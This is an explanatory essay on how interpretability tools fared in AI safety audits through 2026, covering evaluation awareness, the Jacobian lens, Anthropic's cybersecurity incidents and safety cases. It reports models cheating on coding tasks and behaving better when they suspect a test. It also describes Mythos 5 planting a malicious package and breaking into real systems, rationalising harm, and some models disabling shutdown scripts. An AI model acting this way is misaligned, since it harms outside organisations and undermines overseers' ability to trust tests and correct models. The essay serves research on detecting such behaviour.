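By 2026, Anthropic was also using interpretability tools to check whether models suspected they were being tested without mentioning it, as it had with NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview, a more capable model, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without saying so in writing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the rate was much higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy, which is where a developer most needs a reliable result.

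The newest figures are for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and an AI judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to a particular choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

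cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. The complaint is fair. If the judge is right, awareness influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts, but a model might have become more honest in half of those and more careless in the other half. It might also have made only trivial changes, such as adding a polite disclaimer.

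*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an outside experiment that shows how much the effect can matter. The experiment placed models in a programming environment that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
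|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated about a fifth as often when the prompt mentioned the benchmark, while the older model's cheating rate hardly changed. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single environment for this comparison, and calls the work very tentative. Still, the experiment measured something that the white-box score doesn't, and it needed no access to the model's internals.

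It is also unclear how high a white-box score would have to be to delay a release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remained low, but described the company's decisions about risk categories as "a function of vibes". He wanted Anthropic to say what higher number would have changed its decision on biology, and readers could ask the same about the 43%.

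### The Jacobian lens

NLAs describe an activation in whole paragraphs, many of which contain false statements. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which gives only a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains how it works:

1. Take an activation at one layer and calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change the last layer's activation, at the same token and at every later one. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
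2. Average the tables over many token positions in 1,000 prompts resembling the text on which models first train.
3. Multiply a new activation by the averaged table, then turn the result into a score for each token in the same way that the model's last layer does.

In symbols, with $h_{\ell,t}$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right).$$

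The average is over prompts, positions $t$ and positions $t'$ at or after $t$. "Norm" rescales the activation, $W_U$ is the model's own table for converting activations into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Averaging makes the readout useful because it leads the lens to favour concepts that the model is generally ready to put into words over ones that affect its next word in only one context. Suppose one direction raises the score of "Paris" by 3 in a single prompt about French geography and has no effect in the other 999 prompts. Its average effect is only 0.003. A direction that raises the score of "test" by 0.5 in every prompt has an average effect of 0.5.

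When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As it did, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "panic" that the model did not write, and sometimes "fake" or "fictional". When the researchers removed the representations behind such signs of test awareness, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies it had otherwise concealed, much as Sonnet 4.5 did under steering.

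The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code. These examples are striking, but they don't measure how often the lens detects such flaws. A researcher who already knows the flaw will recognise "bias" in a list of words much more easily than one who doesn't.

The paper compares the representations that the lens finds to a "global workspace". In the neuroscience theory of that name, the brain makes a small selection of its information available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing happens outside the workspace. The researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experience. Their practical claim is that models reason with the same representations they would use to talk.

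In one test, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, although they hadn't directly trained for that. Removing the representations added by the training largely reversed the improvement, which is good evidence that the lens finds something that influences behaviour.

The lens still has several known weaknesses:

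- It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes many names and phrases.
- In roughly the first third of the model's layers, its output is mostly noise. In the last few layers, it mainly shows the next word.
- It relies on small changes and on averages, so it only approximates what an activation does in a particular prompt.

A more basic limit for safety work is that most of a model's features lie outside this workspace. A model still writes fluently, understands its input and draws many automatic inferences when the workspace is suppressed. Hugging Face's *J-Space* discusses an experiment with Spanish text in which an intervention disrupted the model's ability to report and reason about the language but not its automatic processing of it. A harmful habit that was equally automatic might never appear in the lens.

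The paper also describes extensions that can capture longer words and phrases. Other variants, which count only immediate effects or hold the model's attention patterns fixed, gave broadly similar results. Anthropic has since used a related tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. It is also limited to single words. Anthropic published commentaries on the work from outside researchers, including Dehaene, Naccache and Nanda. Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

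### What the checks missed in 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 severely tested all these methods. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. The company found a fourth incident in August.

The worst incident involved Mythos 5. Its task was to steal a piece of secret data from a fictional company. According to its prompt, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model spent most of the session trying to register an account on PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from, so that it could plant a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems eventually installed the package. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's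 live database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all of this as a simulation.

In a separate exercise, the UK AI Security Institute ran seven models 122 times in total and deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

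Checks before release had found part of the problem. In its June system card, Anthropic rated the behaviour of Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. It also noted that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability showed it was aware these actions were transgressive. The internal tools had therefore added important information about the type of misbehaviour, but they didn't reveal how far the model would go. Anthropic concluded in September that its auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

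The immediate reason was that Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. After the incidents it built one, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. A flaw that appears that often in a suitable test can be found without interpretability tools. Current tools wouldn't have removed the need for the scenario either, because they analyse the activations a model produces on a given input and can't detect a tendency regardless of what the model is doing.

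Pre-release tests also failed to settle a choice between two versions of the model. Anthropic had trained one version with a few exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. It released the version without the exercises because employees found it more usable and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

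### What internal evidence added afterwards

Anthropic first reported that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on the models' statements. Its second investigation of Mythos 5 combined several kinds of evidence.

| What the researchers did | What they found | Uses internals? |
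|---|---|---|
| Showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model's reasoning during the incident clearly did so for about 1% of its actions | No |
| Described a follow-up question as a private note | Admissions of possible real harm rose from 13% to 27% | No |
| Added evidence of reality just before the model committed to the attack | The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted about as often as before | No |
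| Told the model plainly that the host was live on the public internet | It stopped trying to upload the package there, though 22% of runs involved looking for a simulated alternative | No |
| Used the template lens where its reasoning called the environment simulated | Words of uncertainty were elevated at 11.6% of tokens, against 8.2% in a matched control | Yes |
| Used an NLA on 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation | In 44, the description suggested that the environment was real | Yes |

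Most of the explanation comes from the experiments that didn't use the model's internals. They show that the model could recognise the evidence, that its context biased how it read that evidence, and that ordinary doubt wasn't enough to stop it. In one experiment, a reminder of the exercise's scope stopped the model in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three turns separated them. This suggests that the model's own recent activity made it more likely to continue.

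The two internal results address whether the model had doubts it didn't express, which the other results can't settle. Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive". That seems right, since the gap in the template lens is only 3.4 percentage points. The NLA's figure is even harder to interpret without knowing how often it would output "real" if everything had been simulated. In one case, the model was filling in what it called a simulated payment page while the NLA described a real one. The NLA may have detected a hidden belief or may have described a page that did look real.

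Signs of rationalisation are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic questioned the model at many points in the transcript and applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which the model described its actions as harmless. For 103 of these answers, the NLA's descriptions consistently included phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for why it could continue, so the phrase might describe the text rather than a hidden motive.

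The second incident included a comparison that could help with this. An unreleased research model had attacked outside systems after its assigned target shut down. Researchers asked the model 300 times whether it would proceed if it knew its target was real. It answered no in 225 of them, but carried on after 210 of those 225 answers. The NLA detected signs of rationalisation in 10 of those 210, and no reliable sign in answers after which the model acknowledged the truth and stopped. But if the comparison included only the other 15 "no" answers, finding no sign would be unsurprising, because at the same rate 15 answers would contain none about half the time.

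In the third incident, internal tools had little to uncover because Opus 4.7 had written openly that it was attacking a real website, which it assumed was part of the exercise. It acted against the site in about 69% of unmodified replays, 23% of replays with a notice that access was forbidden, and none of the replays in which the operator's instructions prohibited access. Editing the transcript was enough to show that the model's assumption about permission mattered more than whether the target was real.

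Anthropic's researchers say they trust a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions the most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. They're less certain about interpretability tools and about replaying edited transcripts. In this investigation, the replays produced much larger effects than the interpretability tools did.

Sonnet 4.5 apparently behaved better when it recognised a test, but in these incidents Mythos 5 behaved worst while insisting that nothing was real. In the simulated version of the exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, which makes cheema's question about direction more pressing. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of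 its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### Probes in production

The internal tools used most routinely are much simpler. A probe adds very little computation because it reads activations the model has already computed, so a company can run one on every conversation. Google DeepMind reported early in 2026 that it had put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to detect misuse. It also found that probes trained on short texts could fail on long ones, a problem that is easy to miss with small benchmarks.

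Anthropic tested the classifiers that guard its products against cyberattacks on transcripts of the first three incidents. Every classifier raised an alarm within the first 7,000 tokens. The instructions alone would have triggered them, so the researchers also collected probe scores on the models' actions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many before the model reached the internet, and a single flagged turn would have ended the session.

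This is probably the strongest practical result for white-box methods in the episode, but it has little to do with detecting misalignment. The classifiers recognise offensive hacking, which was the assigned task, so they couldn't have distinguished a model attacking its permitted target from one attacking an unauthorised one. They would have prevented the break-ins by stopping the exercise, and Anthropic switches them off in security evaluations because they raise so many alarms.

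Anthropic also tried a monitor that reads transcripts for signs of sabotage and unusual recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In theory, a monitor that reads activations might be harder to mislead in this way. But if biased reasoning produces a false belief, that belief could appear in the activations too, so this would need testing on cases like these.

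### The roadmap goal that Anthropic retired

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap of February 2026 set a more modest and more specific goal than Amodei's, with a target date of 1 October 2026. The goal was called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document that describes how Claude should behave. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of old targets, alignment assessments would use both interpretability and other techniques, and the company would aim to use interpretability "in such a way that it produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone".

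The company was highly confident that it would achieve the parts of the goal that didn't involve interpretability. It was only moderately confident about the parts that did, partly because using interpretability on a new model might take longer than the time available before release. A July update changed the wording about keeping the constitution current but not the passage on interpretability.

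On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it was retiring the goal in its current form while it considered which goals were most effective for alignment. Anthropic described interpretability as an important part of alignment assessments and noted that all recent system cards include evidence from it. It also acknowledged that it hadn't tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models as extensively as it had intended.

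The statement doesn't directly address whether interpretability produced meaningful signal beyond behavioural methods. The tools' appearance in every system card shows that Anthropic uses them, but not that they changed any conclusions. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment and the measurements of unspoken suspicion seem to meet the original wording, since ordinary tests would have missed what they found. The evidence from the incident investigation is more doubtful. Anthropic probably met this part of the goal in a weak sense, but didn't show how useful the extra signal was.

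Another goal on the same roadmap had a clearer standard. Anthropic promised an automated method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed everything participants in its bug bounty could find. It then compared the two on eight questions and three generations of classifiers, and reported that the automated method won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. The October statement could have reported an equally clear result if the alignment goal had required teams with internal access to find more flaws than teams without it.

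### How far Anthropic has met the 2027 goal

Amodei did not attach such a test to his goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he did name the main kinds of problem he wanted a scan to find, so we can check the record on each.

| Kind of problem | What interpretability has detected | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lying and deception | Possible unspoken doubts in Mythos 5, and some planted secrets | A detection rate for lies that arise naturally |
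| Seeking power | Related features, and words such as "leverage" in safety tests | Evidence that these distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one |
| Weakness to jailbreaks | Some attempts at misuse, through probes in production | A way to find a model's weaknesses before anyone exploits them |
| Cognitive strengths and weaknesses | Explanations of individual abilities and errors | A broad assessment that adds to ordinary benchmarks |

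Detection of a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested has the best support, but it isn't on this list. Such suspicion matters a great deal because it affects how far people can trust other results, but detecting it doesn't reveal what the model would do without a test. The strongest result on jailbreaks is the automated search, and Anthropic doesn't credit interpretability in its account of that search.

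The evidence is weakest for the "reliably" part of the goal. Neither the white-box audit score nor the NLA's signal that an environment is real has a published false-alarm rate. Researchers can measure such rates on models with planted flaws. In the hidden-objective audit, which used such a model, the best result without access to training data was 12 to 15%. Production probes could do much better on the narrow things they look for, but flagging hacking during an authorised hacking exercise doesn't count as detecting a problem with the model.

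Nobody has measured whether the tools detect "most" problems, either. The incidents include only one flaw that arose naturally and later proved serious in a model that Anthropic had examined with interpretability before release. Anthropic found with these tools that the model internally represented its reckless actions as unacceptable, but didn't learn how severe the problem was until after the model had broken into real systems. This might generously be called a partial detection. Anthropic hasn't met the goal as of early December 2026, and one case isn't enough to tell how close it is.

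## How research teams revised their expectations

A team that abandons a research goal gives up tools it spent years building, so the decision is good evidence of what its members now expect. A published forecast is often weaker evidence, because its author loses little by being wrong. But it can be hard to tell why a team changed its goal. It may have concluded that it couldn't reach the old one, other work may have become more urgent, or its members may think they have less time than they once assumed. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both moved their interpretability teams away from full reverse-engineering. They announced the changes about a year apart, and their reasons only partly overlap.

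### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic work

Nanda's expectations changed before his team announced anything. In July 2025 he gave an interview to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, who summarised the change as going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". The two could be worth the same. For example, a 5% chance of a benefit of 100 and a 50% chance of a benefit of 10 both have an expected value of 5. Nanda had lowered his view of the most that interpretability could achieve, but he still expected it to be useful.

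Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, explained that the team had spent the past year moving from complete reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability, which they judge by its results on concrete safety tasks. They now pick a safety problem and then a "proxy task" that stands in for it on today's models, such as finding the hidden goal of a model organism. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail. After about two weeks of open-ended exploration, they must check whether it is leading anywhere.

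The researchers revised their expectations partly because they thought ambitious work, their own and other people's, had progressed less than they had hoped. Near-complete reverse-engineering still looked far off. Larger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in their errors, which suggests that the errors contain real content as well as noise. Backup components, such as the spare attention heads in GPT-2 small, made it hard to tell what a component does by switching it off. There was also no sign that models built to be interpretable would become cheap enough to compete at the frontier.

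The team suspects that networks contain some prominent, interpretable structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It thinks the field has mostly succeeded in explaining the interpretable structure. If so, early successes were a poor guide to later progress, because researchers had explained the easiest parts first.

Another reason, unrelated to failure, was that models had begun to do things worth investigating, such as changing their behaviour when they recognised a test. Researchers had rarely observed this before 2025. The team also thought it plausible that AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, would arrive within two to five years, and it particularly valued research that would produce useful results by then. Someone who agreed with the team about the science but was confident that AGI was decades away would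 feel less urgency. The team argued that frequent checks against reality would help even in that case.

DeepMind's change is evidence both that the old goal was going badly and that new opportunities had appeared. The researchers answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether they were just giving up, and conceded that, strictly speaking, they had given up on complete reverse-engineering. They couldn't rule out that it would work with more time and investment, and they wanted some people to continue pursuing it. They said the strongest argument for the change was now that the new approach seemed to have more impact.

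Google DeepMind's leading example of pragmatic interpretability was the work by Lindsey's team at Anthropic on steering Sonnet 4.5 away from evaluation awareness. The example is slightly awkward because, by Google DeepMind's own account, the work began with curiosity about what would happen if the model thought people were really using it. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it attempt blackmail, and the researchers had to keep experimenting to understand why. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. The work is therefore also decent evidence for open-ended exploration, at least by people with early access to new models.

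### Anthropic's new priorities

Lindsey announced Anthropic's change on 3 December 2026. His team now gives more weight to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is concentrating on monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research, at several levels of abstraction, on how models think and generalise.

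Lindsey first cites new needs for interpretability. One is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less complete guide to its thinking. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, people who only read what models write will miss more problems. Another need arose after the security incidents of 2026, when Anthropic had to explain publicly what its models were "thinking" as they attacked real systems.

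These needs would have been urgent even if the old programme had been going well. But a complete understanding of the models would also have met them, so a team that expected to have one within 18 months would have had good reason to continue the programme. The change therefore suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect full reverse-engineering to succeed that soon, though it is much weaker evidence about the longer term.

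The team now builds tools such as the J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026. The original Jacobian lens gives equal weight to every position in the text it averages over, although some are very noisy. The new version sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each cluster and learns how much weight to give it, which in practice mostly means discarding the clusters that give poor readouts. In the researchers' tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the rest of the network.

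The two teams' decisions aren't independent evidence, because Lindsey and several other Anthropic researchers commented on drafts of DeepMind's announcement, and their work was its main example. Most of the field hadn't followed the two teams by the end of 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. A few months earlier, Nanda had put the number of people in mechanistic interpretability at a couple of hundred.

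### The case for carrying on

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that people were dismissing the ambitious programme too soon. Gao had worked on OpenAI's sparse, readable models, but he was giving his own opinion, not the company's.

Gao compared full understanding to a debugger. Printing a few values as a program runs gives a programmer only small and possibly misleading clues about a fault. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect it directly, which often exposes wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao thought a mechanistic explanation could similarly distinguish between two accounts of a model, such as honest and scheming, that predict the same outward behaviour. He also expected such knowledge to last longer, because people who know why a safety method works are more likely to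 notice when it is about to stop working.

Gao argued that good tests do exist for ambitious work. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations, or switch off everything outside a circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao took these scores as a sign that there was plenty of measurable progress to make, but they also show how far off the goal is.

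Gao's main evidence of progress was a comparison with the 2022 circuit for "Mary and John". That circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves out the MLPs. The sparse models use about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours he considers roughly as complex. The comparison favours the newer work, because the 2022 circuit came from an existing model and the others came from models trained to be readable. Gao acknowledged this but guessed that his team's techniques would extend to existing models. He hoped next for a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018, from which researchers might learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

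One commenter asked what full understanding of a large model would mean, since nobody could hold all its details in their head. The commenter argued that even a reliable answer to a single question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidated it, which would still involve all the details. If Gao would accept well-supported answers without that guarantee, the commenter didn't see why he should call the programme ambitious instead of pragmatic.

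Another commenter answered that developers who train a model until a detector stops raising alarms may get a model that evades the detector. Someone who understood the cause of the alarm could fix it directly, so deep understanding should remain useful for longer than a detector. The commenter considered a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its current results look very limited. Gao's programme looks reasonable by that standard, though a team that expects AGI in three years might sensibly leave it to others.

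A reader of DeepMind's announcement went further and doubted whether anyone can choose important research by its expected impact. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The DeepMind researchers had already partly conceded this. They disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but expected it to get too much anyway because researchers enjoy it.

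In August 2025, Chris Potts responded to a wider range of sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Some sceptics think neural networks are too complex to explain. Potts replied that networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on explaining, because people design and build them. He also gave several counterexamples to the view that the field has improved nothing. One was the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. This discovery led to better designs for a rival type of language model.

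Potts conceded much more on safety, where he thought interpretability had not come close to its goal. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards users. People noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or any other mechanistic analysis. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour. He would also invest in interpretability for when such testing begins to fail, which is close to the reason Lindsey gave for acting in 2026.

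The most optimistic argument is that the field is young and that AI can now do much of the work. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* expresses confidence that the tools can be ready before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Cammarata, also at Goodfire, wants to test explanations "at agentic scale", with AI agents running the experiments.

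AI agents tend to progress fastest when a computer can score their attempts, as it can with Gao's tests. It's quite plausible that agents will soon raise those scores sharply, but they may do so without improving anyone's understanding. Google DeepMind warns that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy task will fit its quirks instead of solving the underlying problem. How much AI speeds up the field will therefore depend heavily on whether people can write tests that are hard to pass without solving that problem.

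### Why forecasts went wrong

Poor measures are a good explanation for the failures of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody knew what a smaller error would allow them to do. The researchers now call their reliance on this measure a significant tactical error and think they would have learned much faster from proxy tasks. They had predicted that SAE probes would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false when they tried such tasks. They say they would also have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against evaluation awareness, which was wrong too. In at least one study, SAEs did seem better at detecting personal information, though not on purely English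 data.

Tasks can also mislead researchers. Nanda told Wiblin about a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked for directions to the tower, the model gave train routes to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the original fact. Later work found that if a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered Rome. The edit had apparently masked the original fact without replacing it. The researchers had tested whether the edit changed answers to related questions, but not to unrelated ones.

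A correct forecast about interpretability can also look wrong when a better alternative appears. Many early forecasts assumed that, without interpretability, developers would have only a model's answers to go on, but models later began to write out their reasoning. In a DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems, even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that shutdown did, the model always complied. Methods that use a model's internals take a lot of resources to apply to so large a model, so the researchers had started with the simplest methods and stopped there because those worked. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally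 resisted shutdown under the same instruction.

Improved baselines don't explain why SAEs lost to ordinary probes. Logistic regression is decades older than SAEs, and researchers had underestimated it. Written reasoning may also lose its advantage, which could make interpretability more valuable by comparison even if interpretability doesn't improve. Written reasoning is already unreliable in some cases. A model asked which of two elements has the higher atomic number sometimes gave contradictory answers when the order changed, and invented plausible reasoning for both. Nanda called written reasoning extremely convenient but fragile in 2025, and the findings Lindsey cites about Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that he was right to worry.

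Models also changed faster than the tools. Researchers developed circuit analysis to explain how a model chooses a single next token. Modern agents choose tokens partly at random, call outside programs and act over thousands of steps, so an explanation of how a model gets from Dallas to Austin does little to explain a long hacking session. But this can't be the main reason for the disappointments, since researchers still lack a complete account of the "Mary and John" behaviour in GPT-2 small, which hasn't changed since 2019. New models sometimes helped interpretability. Their evaluation awareness led to one of its best practical results, and Cammarata found that ordinary improvements to an image model's architecture made its last layer much easier to read, which is consistent with Olah's 2019 forecast.

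Finally, some apparent forecasts may have been partly attempts to recruit. In his 2025 essay, Amodei urged other people to work on interpretability and warned rival companies that Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from it, to encourage them to invest too. His own prediction, 2030 to 2035, was more cautious than his 2027 goal, as one would expect if he had made the goal ambitious to attract people. This suggests a recruiting motive but doesn't prove one, because people can sincerely aim for a date they will probably miss. Recruiting also can't explain the mistaken predictions about SAE probes, which had no obvious value as advertising. The field had little trouble attracting people anyway, growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in the five years before Nanda's interview. By then, he thought it was probably too popular compared with other safety research.

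### Where the pessimists were wrong

Pessimists also made mistakes, some of which may have slowed research. Tigges and colleagues point out that much of the field turned to learned features because neurons looked too muddled to study. If Cammarata is even partly right, researchers gave up on neurons too early and spent years on a harder problem than necessary.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful. They chose neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These results are more modest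 than researchers' original hopes for SAEs, but using neurons requires no training or labels.

Researchers were also too pessimistic about audits. In 2025, DeepMind's researchers doubted that the search methods used successfully in the hidden-objective game would work on a real problem. Their criticism of the game was fair, but the agents that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested in 2026 sometimes found the motive without the training data. Potts wrote that he had no safety success to point to, but a few months later Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5 was a reasonable candidate.

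Interpretability helped to show that Nanda was right to be pessimistic about another field, unlearning, which tries to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Nanda had told Wiblin that the field should be called "knowledge suppression". When Shone and Dunlap examined public models that were supposed to have forgotten material useful for cyberattacks, they found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and their analysis of neurons helped explain how. Test scores alone can't distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge, because accuracy falls either way. The difference matters to anyone who publishes a model's weights, because people with the weights can undo suppression much more easily than they can restore removed knowledge.

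## How much a safety case can rest on interpretability

A developer has to decide whether a model is safe enough to use, even if nobody fully understands how it works. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries with dangerous products, such as aviation and nuclear power, already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" because the company doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

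### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim in a safety case states what must be true, such as "this model will not sabotage our safety research when staff use it to write code". The evidence is whatever the developer has measured or observed. The argument connects the two, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones that people can check.

Suppose a developer argues that its model won't attempt sabotage, that it would fail if it tried, and that monitoring would catch it in time. Any one of these claims would be enough, so a weakness in one does limited damage to the safety case. The case is more fragile if the developer argues instead that the model has no harmful goals because tests found none, and that the tests are trustworthy because the model couldn't have fooled them. The first claim then depends on the second, so if the model could have fooled the tests, their clean results are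 very weak evidence.

Interpretability could play any of three roles in a safety case:

- **Sole proof:** researchers look inside the model and conclude from this alone that it has no harmful goals.
- **One of several checks:** an internal audit adds to behavioural tests, monitoring and limits on what the model can reach, any of which might catch a flaw that the others miss.
- **Support for other tests:** internal tools show how far to trust a behavioural result, as when researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 away from suspecting a test.

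Interpretability must meet by far the highest standard when it is the only evidence in a safety case, because nothing else would catch the audit's mistakes. The standard is much lower when it supports another test. For example, researchers can use a steering vector to show that one reassuring test result was misleading, even if the vector would be useless for finding hidden goals.

### The 2024 sketches

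Anthropic once thought a safety case might have to rest almost entirely on interpretability. In 2023, it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to its models' abilities. It said then that later models might require interpretability methods that could show mechanistically that a model was unlikely to do anything catastrophic, and it called this an unsolved research problem.

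Anthropic explored the idea in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024). ASL-4 was its label for models that might cause catastrophic harm, either through misuse or by acting on their own. One sketch relies on mechanistic interpretability, and another on AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if the model tries to get around them. The third argues that training gave the model no incentive to develop harmful goals. Anthropic presented the sketches as hypothetical examples, not as policies or predictions, and said that none fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

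A case that rests on interpretability needs at least four assumptions:

1. Harmful planning leaves a trace in the activations that resembles the examples researchers used to build their detector.
2. The tools capture the part of the activations that contains the trace.
3. Researchers have run the model on inputs that would lead it to plan something harmful.
4. The model hasn't learned to plan in a form that the tools miss.

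There is evidence against relying on any of the first three assumptions. Probes that caught models lying when told to lie did much worse on models that had been trained to lie. SAEs leave out information that even a simple probe can use. Before release, Anthropic had no test scenario that would have shown how far Mythos 5 would go. The fourth assumption has been tested less, and it becomes harder to defend if developers train a model until their own detectors stop flagging it.

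### The 2025 pilot

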